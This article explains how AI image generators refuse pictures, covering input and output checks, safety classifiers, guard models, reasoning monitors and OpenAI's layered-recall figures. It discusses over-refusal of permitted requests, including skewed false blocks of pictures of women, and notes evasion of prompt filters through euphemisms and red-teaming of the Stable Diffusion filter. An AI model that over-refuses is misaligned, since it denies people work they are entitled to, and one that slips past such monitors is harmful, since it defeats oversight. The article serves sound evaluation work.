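# Refusals by image generators and how well models judge their own pictures

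## From request to picture: the points at which an image can be refused

An AI image generator is a product that turns a written request, sometimes with an uploaded photo, into a picture. It includes both the model that draws the picture and the software that checks what goes in and what comes out. The checks exist because the model can draw pictures that the large providers' published content policies forbid, such as a fake nude of a classmate or a recruitment poster for an extremist group. People make 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's products alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

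At that volume people can't review the pictures before release, so software does the checking, at two points. Input blocking stops a request because of its text or an uploaded image, before the system draws anything. Output blocking withholds a finished picture because a check found that it breaks policy, so a user can be refused a picture that the system has already made.

Output checks are about as old as the popular image generators. Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released for download in August 2022, came with a small program that compared each finished picture with a list of unwanted concepts and replaced any match with a black image. DALL·E 3 followed in October 2023 as the image generator in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a report on the model's risks and tests, lists refusals by ChatGPT, text classifiers and blocklists that act before the picture is drawn,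 and image classifiers that check it afterward. In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, then its chat model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) adds a new kind of check, a model that reasons about the finished picture.

According to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*, OpenAI released the same image-generation technology to developers as gpt-image-1 in April 2025, followed by gpt-image-1.5 that December. OpenAI shut gpt-image-1 down on October 23, 2026, so tests of it now describe a retired model. ChatGPT Images 2.0 came out on April 21, 2026, the same day as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). Version 2.5 followed on September 8, with OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), and version 2.6 on November 4.

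### One request, step by step

For example, someone at a volleyball club asks ChatGPT for a poster for the club's summer tournament. The request describes a beach volleyball scene with two women at the net, a sunset, and the date in big letters. Nothing in it breaks any policy.

The text goes first to the chat model, which also answers ordinary questions. This model can call a drawing tool, and OpenAI lets it decide when and how. It can also decline in its own words, which is a model refusal. For GPT-4o, OpenAI described the chat model as the "first line of defense". In a system refusal, the surrounding software stops the request and returns an error or nothing at all.

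If the chat model goes ahead, it rewrites the request. In OpenAI's example for developers, the user asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, and the rewritten prompt adds that both animals are "cute and friendly" and that the style should be heartwarming. The chat model rewrites the poster request in the same way, so the drawing model may receive details of clothing, pose or light that nobody at the club typed. With DALL·E 3, OpenAI also used rewriting as a safety measure, having ChatGPT remove the names of public figures and describe branded objects in generic terms.

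The system checks a request against policy before passing it to the drawing model. For Images 2.0, OpenAI used classifiers for this, which are models that output a label or a score. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes checks by a language model instead, but does not specify whether this is the chat model or a second model. A request that passes then goes to a safety monitor, a separate model that reads the request and the picture and decides whether policy allows them. The monitor checks all text and images entering the drawing tool, and if any of them violate policy, the system draws nothing.

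Suppose the club also uploads a photo of its two best players. OpenAI analyses the photo and the instruction together, because the two can each look innocent and still produce a malicious edit. GPT-4o's image generator also used a classifier to sort uploads into three groups: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult and photorealistic child. At launch OpenAI allowed no edits of photorealistic children, and it tuned the classifier to label doubtful cases as children. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, the classifier found 97% of the photorealistic children, but a fifth of the images it labelled as photorealistic children were not. The club's edit could therefore have been refused if one of the players was a twenty-year-old with a young face.

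That 97% is the classifier's recall, which for a check on finished pictures is the share of violating images that it catches. An image is violating if a stated grader judges that it breaks the provider's written content policy. The grader may also be automated. For the tests of Images 2.0, OpenAI used the consensus of ten judgements by an automated grader. Recall means little on its own, since a check that blocked everything would score 100%. The young-looking player would be a false block, which is a permitted picture or request that a check stops. Over-refusal is a system's tendency to refuse permitted requests, measured as the share it refuses, whether the chat model or a later check refuses them. For GPT-4o, OpenAI reported the complement, the share of permitted requests that went through, as "not_overrefuse".

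Once the inputs are cleared, the system draws the poster, and the monitor checks it before the user sees it. In Images 2.5, this check applies a policy on biological risks, which OpenAI uses for every input and output. The club receives the poster only if it passes.

When DALL·E 3's image classifier flagged a picture as racy, the system ran the prompt again instead of refusing, with a setting that steered the new picture away from whatever had triggered the classifier. The club would have received a tamer poster, presumably without being told about the first one.

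Some requests can be refused at fewer points. A developer's program can send a prompt straight to the drawing model through OpenAI's Image API, so no chat model can refuse it first. OpenAI still filters all prompts and generated images, and the error report can show whether the block came at the input or the output stage. Microsoft documents the same two points of refusal for the image models on its Azure cloud service.

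### How the picture comes about

Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 3 are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. In training, a program takes a picture x₀ and mixes it with random static ε, in a proportion that depends on a step number t:

x_t = √ā_t · x₀ + √(1 − ā_t) · ε

The quantity ā_t falls from nearly 1, where the mixture is almost all picture, to nearly 0, where it is almost all static. A neural network receives the mixture, the step number and the picture's caption, and learns to predict the static. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static and uses the network to remove a little of the predicted static in each of a few dozen rounds, with the prompt guiding the predictions. A plain diffusion model cannot answer questions about the finished picture because it produces only images.

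A unified multimodal model can both read and produce text and images. OpenAI places GPT-4o's image generation here and calls it an autoregressive model "natively embedded within ChatGPT", in contrast with the diffusion of DALL·E. An autoregressive model builds its output one piece at a time. In a common design an encoder turns pictures into sequences of tokens, as language models do with text, and each token stands for something like a patch of the image. The model gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the prompt and on all the tokens so far, the program draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats. The probability of the whole picture is the product of the probabilities at each step:

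p(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) · p(x₂ | x₁, prompt) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, prompt)

A decoder then turns the tokens into pixels. OpenAI has published few details about how GPT-4o does this, and some other unified models use a diffusion component for the final rendering. Either way, the same model can then take the finished picture as input and answer questions about it.

Both methods use randomness, so the same request can produce different pictures. A diffusion model begins with new static every time, and an autoregressive model samples its tokens at random. If a chat model rewrites the request, the prompt's wording may also change. Keeping the random numbers and the wording fixed generally reproduces the same picture, but chat products do not normally work that way. In a test of demographic bias, OpenAI ran prompts such as "a doctor" twenty times each. With GPT-4o, the person's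 apparent gender changed at least once for 46% of the prompts about individuals, and their apparent race did for 85%. For DALL·E 3 the figures were 35% and 52%.

### When a permitted request gives a forbidden picture

OpenAI counted only gender and race, but clothing and posture vary in the same way. The same request for a beach volleyball poster could produce two athletes at a net, a swimsuit advertisement, or an image that a check on sexual content would stop.

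This did happen with an early version of DALL·E 3, on prompts that had even less to do with sex. OpenAI found that a request for someone "enjoying a leisurely picnic in the park" occasionally produced a suggestive picture, as did a request for two men chasing a woman as she runs away. The problem was worst in pictures of women. By launch, the rate had fallen to 0.7% on prompts OpenAI had assembled to provoke such pictures. The early version also drew public figures whom the prompts hadn't named.

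An unsafe prompt can also give a safe picture. When OpenAI trained an image classifier for DALL·E 3, it first labelled pictures as safe or unsafe by their prompts. Some of the unsafe prompts had given safe pictures, and the wrong labels made the classifier worse. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 in its standard mode, the grader found violations in only 22% of the pictures, even though the prompts were written to produce them. Users can also get forbidden pictures without using forbidden words. OpenAI's testers did this with an early version of DALL·E 3, for example by asking for "red liquid" instead of blood. A provider that checked only the prompts would therefore block many harmless pictures and let through a good number of forbidden ones.

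So the check on the finished picture has two things in front of it at once, the user's request and the drawing model's work, and it can block a harmless request for either of two reasons. Let v be the chance that a permitted prompt gives a violating image, r the recall of the check, and f the share of permitted pictures that it blocks by mistake. Then

chance of a withheld picture = v · r + (1 − v) · f

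If v = 1%, r = 90% and f = 2%, which are invented but not unreasonable numbers, the user doesn't get the picture about 2.9% of the time. In nearly a third of those cases, the check was correct and the error was in the drawing model's output.

The first term is hard to classify because the check is right to block the picture, but the user is still refused a permitted request. An over-refusal test that counts refused requests will include it. The club that asked for a poster cannot tell a correct block from a false one. It can only try again, and the same request may well go through because each attempt generates a new picture.

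### Who judges the picture

The phrase "an AI model judging its own output" can refer to three arrangements, which differ in how much the judge has in common with the generator.

The judge can be a classifier unrelated to the model that drew the picture. OpenAI built one for its DALL·E 3 model by joining a ready-made image encoder, CLIP, to a small model that turned the encoder's output into a safety score. The classifier was a separate network from the drawing model, and its only input was the picture. Once the system used the classifier's score to steer a second drawing, a pass from the same classifier was weaker evidence that the new picture was acceptable, because the picture had been steered toward a passing score.

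A safety monitor may be more closely related to the image generator when both come from the same developer. For GPT-4o, OpenAI described its monitor as a multimodal reasoning model "custom-trained to reason about content policies". The monitor in OpenAI's Images 2.5 also reasons about what the user meant by the prompt. OpenAI does not disclose which model it trained the monitor from. This matters because two models built from the same base, or trained on much the same data, may well miss the same things.

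In a self-check, the model that produced the picture also judges it, which a unified multimodal model can do. The provider needs no second model, and the model can use the whole conversation as context. However, gaps in the model's knowledge may affect both the picture and the check. A model that draws a hate symbol into the background because it never learned what the symbol means is unlikely to recognise it when checking the picture.

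According to OpenAI's cards for GPT-4o, Images 2.0 and Images 2.5, classifiers, safety monitors or both check the finished picture against policy, and the generating model does not. Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text* reported at the release that Images 2.0 can verify its own outputs, but OpenAI presented this as a help with accuracy and did not describe it as a policy check. OpenAI did train the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0, which reasons before it draws, to turn a harmful request into a harmless one, but the model makes that judgement about the request, before any picture exists.

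## Image classifiers that inspect the finished picture

The classifier released with Stable Diffusion in 2022 is the easiest check on finished pictures to study, because anyone could download it and examine how it worked. Developers have since built classifiers that learn from labelled pictures, and then guard models, which take a written policy as input along with the picture. The newer checks generally catch more, but the same model can score very well on one set of pictures and very badly on another. This is partly because whether a picture is acceptable often depends on facts that aren't in it.

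### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

The checker uses CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. One network turns a picture into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, and the other turns text into a vector of the same length. Training moved the vectors of matching pictures and captions closer together, so the vector for a horse photo is closer to the vector for the word "horse" than to the one for "teapot".

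The release came without a description of the checker. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the source code what it does. The developers had run 17 words and phrases for unwanted content through CLIP's text network and stored the resulting vectors. When Stable Diffusion finishes a picture, the checker computes the picture's vector u and compares it with each stored vector cᵢ. The measure is cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

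sim(u, cᵢ) = (u · cᵢ) / (‖u‖ ‖cᵢ‖)

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Every concept has its own threshold tᵢ, and the checker blocks the picture if, for at least one concept,

sim(u, cᵢ) > tᵢ − a

The user then gets a black image. The number a is normally zero, but the checker also stores three vectors for depictions of children. If a picture matches any of them, a becomes 0.01, which makes the check slightly stricter for all 17 concepts.

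Suppose each vector had three numbers instead of 768, and the picture's vector was u = (2, 1, 2) and the vector for "nude" was c = (3, 0, −2), both invented. The product u · c is 6 + 0 − 4 = 2, and the lengths are 3 and about 3.61, so the similarity is 2 / (3 × 3.61), or about 0.185. The real threshold for "nude" was 0.19, so this picture passes. If the person in it looks young enough to match the concept "young girl", the threshold drops to 0.18 and the checker blocks the same picture.

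The real thresholds all lay between 0.18 and 0.22, so small differences in the vector decided the outcome. A single vector also has to represent the whole picture, including the people, their clothes, the setting and the style.

The developers had published the vectors but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues identified 15 of the 17 words exactly by running long word lists through CLIP's text network and looking for vectors that matched the stored ones. A list found in another project's files confirmed the result. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, not violence or gore, and the checker let through pictures of people being killed. The developers said they had hidden the words to spare users explicit content. Rando and colleagues accepted this reason but thought the secrecy did more harm, because people who built apps on Stable Diffusion couldn't find out what the checker ignored.

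The checker also blocked pictures that weren't explicit. When the researchers asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 pictures, none of them explicit. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP places pictures of Trump near the concept "nsfw" (not safe for work). Fifteen pictures are too few to estimate an error rate, but the example shows that a check for nudity can depend on who is in the picture.

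*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) reports a more systematic measurement. Two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe and settled their disagreements by discussion. The Stable Diffusion checker agreed with their labels on 59.0% of the images, compared with 89.2% for a newer moderation service. These figures don't show how often the checker missed unsafe images or blocked safe ones. However, in *OVERT* (2025), Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 with an external image checker refused almost none of their harmless requests, which suggests that misses are the larger problem.

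### Classifiers that learn from labelled pictures

A word like "nude" is a crude description of what a provider wants to block. Labelled examples are a better one. People, or other models, label a large number of pictures as permitted or violating, and a training program adjusts a network until its scores fit the labels. In a simple version the CLIP vector u stays, and the program learns a list of weights w and an offset b:

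score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · u + b))

The score lies between 0 and 1. Training penalises the network by −log(score) on a violating picture and by −log(1 − score) on a permitted one, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. OpenAI's classifier for DALL·E 3, which puts a small model on top of CLIP, is of this type. Other classifiers learn directly from pixels, and some draw a box around the forbidden object.

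These classifiers do badly outside the categories they were trained on. In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested eight of them and Microsoft's Azure moderation service on six sets of pictures, each showing one kind of unsafe content. NudeNet, a common nudity detector, was right on 43.8% of the sexual set and 0% of the sets for hanging, weapons, cigarettes, gunmen and violence. One weapon detector scored 74.2% on weapons, 44.7% on gunmen and 0% on the other four sets. The Azure service scored 88.3% on sexual pictures, 64.8% on hanging and 61.1% on violence, but 0% on weapons, cigarettes and gunmen.

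The comparison shows that a provider that installs only a nudity detector can miss other unwanted content, such as cigarettes, though it is a bit unfair to test the detector on them. The gap in the Stable Diffusion checker was another form of this problem. NudeNet was much faster, however, taking 0.034 seconds per picture, while GPT-4o, a general model that Xu and colleagues also tested as a judge, took about 5 seconds.

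*UnsafeBench* (2024) is the usual reference point for comparing these classifiers. It contains about 10,000 real and AI-generated images in 11 categories, including hate, violence, deception and spam. *UnsafeBench* compared five conventional classifiers, including the Stable Diffusion checker, with three built on vision-language models (language models that also accept pictures). Many later developers test on it, though they don't always accept its labels.

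### Guard models that read a written policy

A guard model is a vision-language model trained further for moderation. It receives the picture and a policy written in ordinary words, and it answers in text. In principle, a provider that changes its rules can edit the policy instead of training a new classifier.

In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) wrote a default policy with nine categories, such as hate, nudity, self-harm and animal cruelty. Each category lists what a picture should not contain and what it may contain. The model rates each picture safe or unsafe and gives the category and a short explanation. So that its ratings would depend on the policy, the researchers took pictures that broke a rule, rewrote the policy so that the rule no longer applied, and trained the model to rate those pictures safe.

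On 824 test pictures, the larger LlavaGuard model blocked 91.4% of those that violated the policy (its recall), and 88.0% of the pictures it blocked were violations (its precision). GPT-4o reached 56.0% recall and 81.1% precision on the same pictures. Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision had perfect precision but only 0.6% recall, so it passed nearly every picture. Meta designed it to moderate conversations that include pictures, and a picture alone seems to give it too little information.

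Google's ShieldGemma 2 puts the question more simply. The prompt contains one rule and asks whether the image violates it, and the model must begin its answer with "Yes" or "No". The score comes from the probabilities of these two words. Without two constants that Google uses for calibration, it is

score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75. The provider can set its own threshold. The model's paper, *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), compares it with three others on about 500 synthetic images for each of three rules. Each table cell gives precision, then recall, in percent.

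| Model | Sexual content | Dangerous content | Violence and gore |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 87.6 / 89.7 | 95.6 / 91.9 | 80.3 / 90.4 |
| Gemma 3, before the extra training | 77.7 / 87.9 | 75.9 / 94.5 | 78.2 / 82.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.3 / 97.7 | 84.4 / 99.0 | 40.2 / 100.0 |
| LlavaGuard 7B, with Google's policy | 67.2 / 98.9 | 82.3 / 89.6 | 39.8 / 100.0 |

GPT-4o mini and LlavaGuard caught every violent picture, but they also blocked most of the permitted ones. Violating pictures made up 32% of the violence set, which puts the share of permitted pictures blocked at about 70% for GPT-4o mini and about 10% for ShieldGemma 2.

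Even that 10% would be a lot in an image generator, because far fewer than a third of ordinary pictures are violent, so the precision measured on the test set wouldn't hold. If 1% of the pictures broke the rule and ShieldGemma 2 made errors at the same rates, only about one in twelve of the pictures it blocked would actually break the rule. The permitted pictures in the test were probably harder to classify than everyday ones, so the true share should be higher.

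The comparison also favours Google's model, since Google wrote the policy, generated the test images and trained ShieldGemma 2 on images from a similar pipeline. The team ran a second test on pictures from UnsafeBench after relabelling them by its own policy, which removed a large part of the violations. For sexual content, ShieldGemma 2's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 88.6 on the internal set to 64.2 on UnsafeBench, still the highest of the four models.

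*SingGuard* (2026), a newer comparison from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, presents a guard model of the same name and a large test. The image part of the test has 10,697 violating pictures and 29,966 permitted ones on sensitive subjects. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two columns and these totals.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Permitted pictures blocked |
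|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVAShield 7B | 34.4% | 99.2% | 68% |
| SingGuard 8B | 69.7% | 96.1% | 15% |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 69.1% | 72.1% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 69.4% | 53.0% | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, a general model | 85.6% | 50.4% | 3% |

LLaVAShield has the highest recall in the table, but it would be unusable in an image generator at this setting. SingGuard does much better, though again on its developer's own test. None of these models has both recall above 90% and a false-block rate below 10% on this set.

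Results also vary widely by type of content. In the *SingGuard* comparison, which used six public sets of images without text prompts, most models had F1 scores of around 0.8 or higher for pornography. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 0.83 there but 0.19 on violence and almost zero on weapons. On UnsafeBench, GPT-5.1 scored only 0.54 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.50, while a much smaller guard model, GuardReasoner-VL, scored 0.84. The large general models can surely recognise a gun or a wound, so their low scores are more likely due to classifying different pictures as unsafe than UnsafeBench's labellers did, as Google's relabellers also did. SingGuard scored about 0.8, but its training data included the training part of UnsafeBench, so it could have learned the labellers' standards.

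### Pictures that are harmful because of their use

Most of these tests cover visible content such as nudity, blood and weapons. Image generators now render text and layout well enough to produce a fake bank record or a clear diagram of a dangerous procedure, neither of which has to look shocking.

In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied "functional visual harm", meaning harm from what a picture enables rather than what it depicts, such as a cheerful cartoon poster with unsafe advice about medication. They had 11 image generators draw such pictures, selected 500 that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful, and added 200 harmless pictures of the same kinds. Five dedicated guard models caught between 1.6% (LlavaGuard) and 44.0% (Shieldstral, a small model from 2026) of the harmful pictures. ShieldGemma 2 wrongly blocked 5.5% of the harmless ones, and the other four models each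 blocked at most 1%.

Llama Guard 4 caught 14.6% from the picture alone and 43.0% when it also received the prompt. The prompt often states what the picture is for, which may be impossible to tell from just a picture of a neat-looking form or certificate.

The written policy matters too. With a general safety policy, GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, caught 62.6% of harmful pictures. Zhu and colleagues then had it go through five harmful functions, such as fabricating evidence or imitating an authority. For each function, it checked whether the relevant content was there, whether the harm was substantial, and whether the picture supported it. Recall rose to 90.8%, and the model blocked none of the 200 harmless pictures. This is encouraging, but the researchers built the procedure around the same five functions as the test. With only 200 harmless pictures, the true rate of false blocks could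 also still be above 1%.

### Why pixels don't settle the matter

Even if a detector identified every object, body part and word in a picture correctly, the provider would still have to decide whether to allow the picture, and two providers could reasonably decide differently. Helff and colleagues give the example of cannabis, which is legal in some countries and illegal in others. They also warn that a guard without detailed guidelines may ban all nudity, including medical and educational pictures.

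In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models judge the same image under different policies. They paired 265 images with various policies to make 2,000 cases. For example, one policy might permit nudity in medical or educational contexts, while a family-safe policy blocks it everywhere. For 262 of the images, the right answer was "block" under some policies and "pass" under others, so a model couldn't succeed by learning which images look unsafe.

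About half of the cases called for a block, so guessing would give an accuracy of around 50%. Llama Guard 4 got 51.4% and ShieldGemma 2 got 50.8%. General models did better: GPT-5.4 got 67.8% and Gemini 3 Flash got 74.2%. People reached 89%. The researchers also trained their own model on pairs of policies that give opposite answers for the same image. It averaged 78.1%, but scored 86.3% on the kinds of policy it had trained on and only 69.9% on new ones, so part of what it learned was specific to those policies. Many guard models seem to apply the standards from their training whatever policy they are given, which undercuts their main selling point, that they accept any policy as input.

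*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports a similar result. LlavaGuard's 7B model scored from 16.7 to 66.1 across five policies, even though Helff and colleagues had trained it specifically to follow changes in the rules.

Artistic nudity is hard to classify even under a fixed policy. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested three nudity classifiers on artistic nudes. The classifiers could not reliably tell artistic from pornographic nudity from the image alone, and additional training on the task didn't solve the problem. A painting and a pornographic photo can show the same body in the same pose, and the difference may lie in the title, the artist's purpose, or where the picture hangs. Riccio and colleagues therefore proposed a method that uses text as well as the image.

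Scientists run into the same difficulty. Psychologists use standard sets of pictures to provoke emotions in experiments, some of which are violent or show nudes. In *Visual Affect Analysis*, Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) sent 1,676 pictures from three such sets to commercial models and asked which emotions people would feel. Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked 88 of the pictures and GPT-4.1 blocked 34. The newer GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash blocked none. The pictures and the scientific purpose were the same, so the difference must come from the models or the rules around them. The researchers supplied these pictures, but a psychologist who wants to generate new ones needs the same exception.

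Satire is also hard to judge because a picture and the words on it can be harmless separately but harmful together, or the reverse. A cartoon that mocks an extremist group may well contain the same symbols as a poster that recruits for it. ShieldGemma 2's developers say that such combinations of text and image are beyond the scope of their model. Facebook's Hateful Memes collection tests for them, and no model in the *SingGuard* comparison had an F1 score above 0.88 on it.

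An image-only classifier also can't determine whether the person shown exists or has agreed to the picture, and it can only estimate their age. An uploaded photo or a name in the prompt can provide some of this information, but the classifier receives neither. This matters because many people would accept a nude of an invented adult in a setting where a nude of a real classmate would be a serious violation, and the two pictures can be equally realistic.

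Commercial systems seem to perform best on sexual content, where classifiers have the longest history. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave image editors pictures from UnsafeBench with various editing instructions. In the sexual category, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image made 65.2% of the edits to pictures labelled "safe" and 24.4% of those to pictures labelled "unsafe", the widest gap of any category. Companies agreed much less about political pictures than about sexual ones, which makes sense. OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini allowed 70.4% of the edits to unsafe political pictures, while Gemini allowed 34.8%. These were checks on uploads rather than on finished pictures, and the instructions affected the results.

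### Whose pictures the classifiers block by mistake

An average false-block rate can hide large differences between groups. In 2023 the Guardian reported that commercial image classifiers gave photos of women higher scores for "raciness" than comparable photos of men. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) examined three widely used nudity classifiers in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*. The classifiers wrongly labelled pictures of women as unsafe more often than pictures of men, including when the women were doing everyday activities. They also made more mistakes on pictures of younger people and of people with lighter skin.

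The skin tone result goes against a common pattern in image recognition, where systems tend to do worse on darker skin. Bias in one system is therefore a poor guide to bias in another, so each provider has to test its own check for bias. For artistic nudes, Riccio and colleagues also found a gender bias, and the style of the artwork affected the results.

An image generator's check might withhold more pictures of women because the drawing model shows them with exposed skin more often, because the classifier blocks women more readily than men in the same clothes, or for both reasons. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) describes recurrent exposed skin in generated pictures of women, and OpenAI had the same problem with early versions of DALL·E 3. Separating the two causes requires comparing pictures that differ only in the person's gender, or having people label the blocked pictures independently.

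The remedies also differ. If the classifier keeps blocking the volleyball club's poster because the drawing model puts the players in ever smaller swimsuits, the provider should fix the drawing model. If the players are decently dressed and the classifier still blocks the poster, better training data or a different threshold for the classifier may help. The audits by Leu, Riccio and their colleagues tested dedicated nudity classifiers, so they don't show whether guard models with a written policy treat women and men more equally.

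## Safety monitors that reason about the finished picture

A guard model usually gives its verdict at once, while a reasoning monitor first generates text about matters such as what the picture shows, what the user asked for and which rules apply. In principle, this helps with pictures that conventional classifiers get wrong. For the volleyball poster, a monitor can consider that the user wanted to advertise a sports event and that beach players wear little clothing, while a nudity detector responds only to the skin.

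In ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI uses the same monitor to check both the inputs and the finished picture. If the monitor fails to recognise a hate symbol in an upload, it will probably miss it in the finished picture too.

In version 2.5, OpenAI kept this arrangement but described the monitor as also reasoning about the user's intent. This could help a lot with pictures that are harmful because of how they are used. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 caught about three times as many such pictures when it also received the prompt. However, users can lie about their intent, and the monitor may be unable to tell whether a fake bank record requested as a film prop is really for a film.

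The monitor's policy on biological risks stems from tests of Images 2.0. OpenAI asked that version for pictures that could help a novice make biotoxins, and a bioweapons expert judged a few of them accurate enough to be useful. OpenAI then tested the monitor on 772 such images and reported recall and precision comparable to those of its text checks, but gave neither figure.

For version 2.5, OpenAI had the model draw its answers to biology and cybersecurity questions, along with its reasoning, and graded only the final answer. The model stayed below OpenAI's thresholds for high capability in both fields, but OpenAI kept the biology policy as a precaution. Reasoning models and human reviewers also look for patterns of biological misuse after users have received their pictures, and OpenAI suspends some of the accounts they find.

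### How the two layers combine

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with 3,112 prompts written to produce pictures that violate policy. The system drew a picture for each prompt, and an automated grader decided which pictures broke the rules. For each one that did, OpenAI recorded whether the prompt layer, which judges the request, would have stopped it, and whether the image layer, which judges the picture, would have.

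OpenAI did this in instant mode (also called standard mode) and in thinking mode. The first run in thinking mode produced so few violating pictures that OpenAI ran the prompts again, for 6,944 pictures in all. The "both layers" and "only the image layer" rows below are calculated by subtraction from OpenAI's totals.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures drawn | 3,112 | 6,944 |
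| Violating pictures | 685 | 464 |
| Both layers caught | 469 | 173 |
| Only the image layer caught | 129 | 184 |
| Only the prompt layer caught | 60 | 49 |
| Neither layer caught | 27 | 58 |

In instant mode, the image layer caught 598 of the 685 violating pictures, a recall of 87.3%. The prompt layer caught another 60, which raised the combined recall to 96.1%. Both layers missed the remaining 27.

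In the live product, the prompt layer acts first. In instant mode, it would have stopped 529 of these 685 requests before the system drew anything, and the image layer would then have withheld 129 finished pictures. In thinking mode, the prompt layer would have stopped 222 requests and the image layer would have withheld 184 pictures. The image layer therefore accounts for about 20% of the catches in instant mode and 45% in thinking mode.

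How much a second layer adds depends on whether it misses the same pictures as the first. If the two layers made their mistakes independently, the combined recall R would be

R = 1 − (1 − r_image) · (1 − r_prompt)

For instant mode, this gives 1 − 0.127 × 0.228, or 97.1%, which is about 20 missed pictures. The actual number was 27, so the layers missed a few more of the same pictures than they would by chance. For thinking mode, the formula predicts 56 misses, and there were 58. The prompt layer is therefore a useful second check, even though it never examines a finished picture.

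The same arithmetic applies to false blocks. If each layer wrongly blocked 1% of permitted requests, independently of the other, the pair would block 1.99%. A developer who adds a layer to raise recall will therefore block more permitted requests, unless they also make the layers more lenient.

### Why recall fell in thinking mode

In thinking mode the layers caught 406 of the 464 violating pictures, so combined recall fell to 87.5%. Yet the share of tests that ended safely hardly moved, from 99.1% to 99.2%. Both figures can be right because the share of unsafe pictures shown depends on two quantities, the share v of pictures that violate policy and the combined recall R:

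unsafe pictures shown = v · (1 − R)

Instant mode: (685 / 3,112) × (27 / 685) = 27 / 3,112 = 0.87%

Thinking mode: (464 / 6,944) × (58 / 464) = 58 / 6,944 = 0.84%

Thinking mode produced less than a third as many violating pictures per prompt, but the layers missed more than three times as large a share of them, so the number that got through per prompt stayed nearly the same.

OpenAI attributes the smaller number of violating pictures to training, which taught the thinking model to turn harmful requests into harmless ones. The likeliest reason for the lower recall is that this training removed the easy cases. Suppose instant mode draws 200 blatant and 50 subtle violations, and the monitor catches 98% of the blatant ones and 80% of the subtle ones. It catches 236 of 250, a recall of 94.4%. If thinking mode leaves only 50 blatant and 40 subtle violations, the same monitor catches 81 of 90,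 and its recall is 90%. The monitor is no worse than before. (All these numbers are invented.)

The prompt layer's recall fell from 77.2% to 47.8%, a much larger drop than the image layer's. This fits the explanation above if the prompts that still produced violating pictures were the innocent-looking ones. But thinking mode can also search the web and plan detailed compositions, and the resulting pictures may be harder to judge. OpenAI's figures aren't enough to separate the two causes.

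The model's training and the checks around it overlap a good deal, and the checks would probably have stopped much of what the training prevented. With the same recall as instant mode, thinking mode would have shown unsafe pictures in about 0.26% of the tests instead of 0.84%. The training still benefits users, who can get a harmless picture where instant mode would have refused.

The test is too small to show which mode is safer. With only 27 missed pictures in instant mode and 58 in thinking mode, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.6% to 1.3% and 0.6% to 1.1%, respectively. The second interval should be wider, because OpenAI ran the same prompts more than once and a single tricky prompt could produce several misses. The drop in recall is large enough that chance is a less likely explanation. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, where far fewer people ask for forbidden pictures.

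Recall therefore depends on the generator as well as the monitor. If a developer puts the same monitor behind a safer generator, recall may well fall even though the monitor has not got worse.

### The test of Images 2.5

OpenAI's card for version 2.5 sorts the outcomes of the whole system into safe pictures, blocks, and unsafe pictures shown, whereas the card for Images 2.0 showed what each layer caught. The newer card covers the two models that make up version 2.5, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, and a new run of Images 2.0 as the baseline.

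| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

Both new models showed fewer unsafe pictures than Images 2.0, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI gave no counts with these percentages, but they fit 34, 44 and 51 unsafe pictures out of 3,112. That is the number of prompts in the test of Images 2.0, so OpenAI may have used the same prompts.

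OpenAI compared the models prompt by prompt with McNemar's test, which sets aside the prompts on which two models had the same outcome and calculates how often coin tosses would split the rest at least as unevenly. If no prompt got an unsafe picture past the checks with both Images 2.0 and Sunburst, the inferred counts leave 85 prompts, split 51 to 34. Coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

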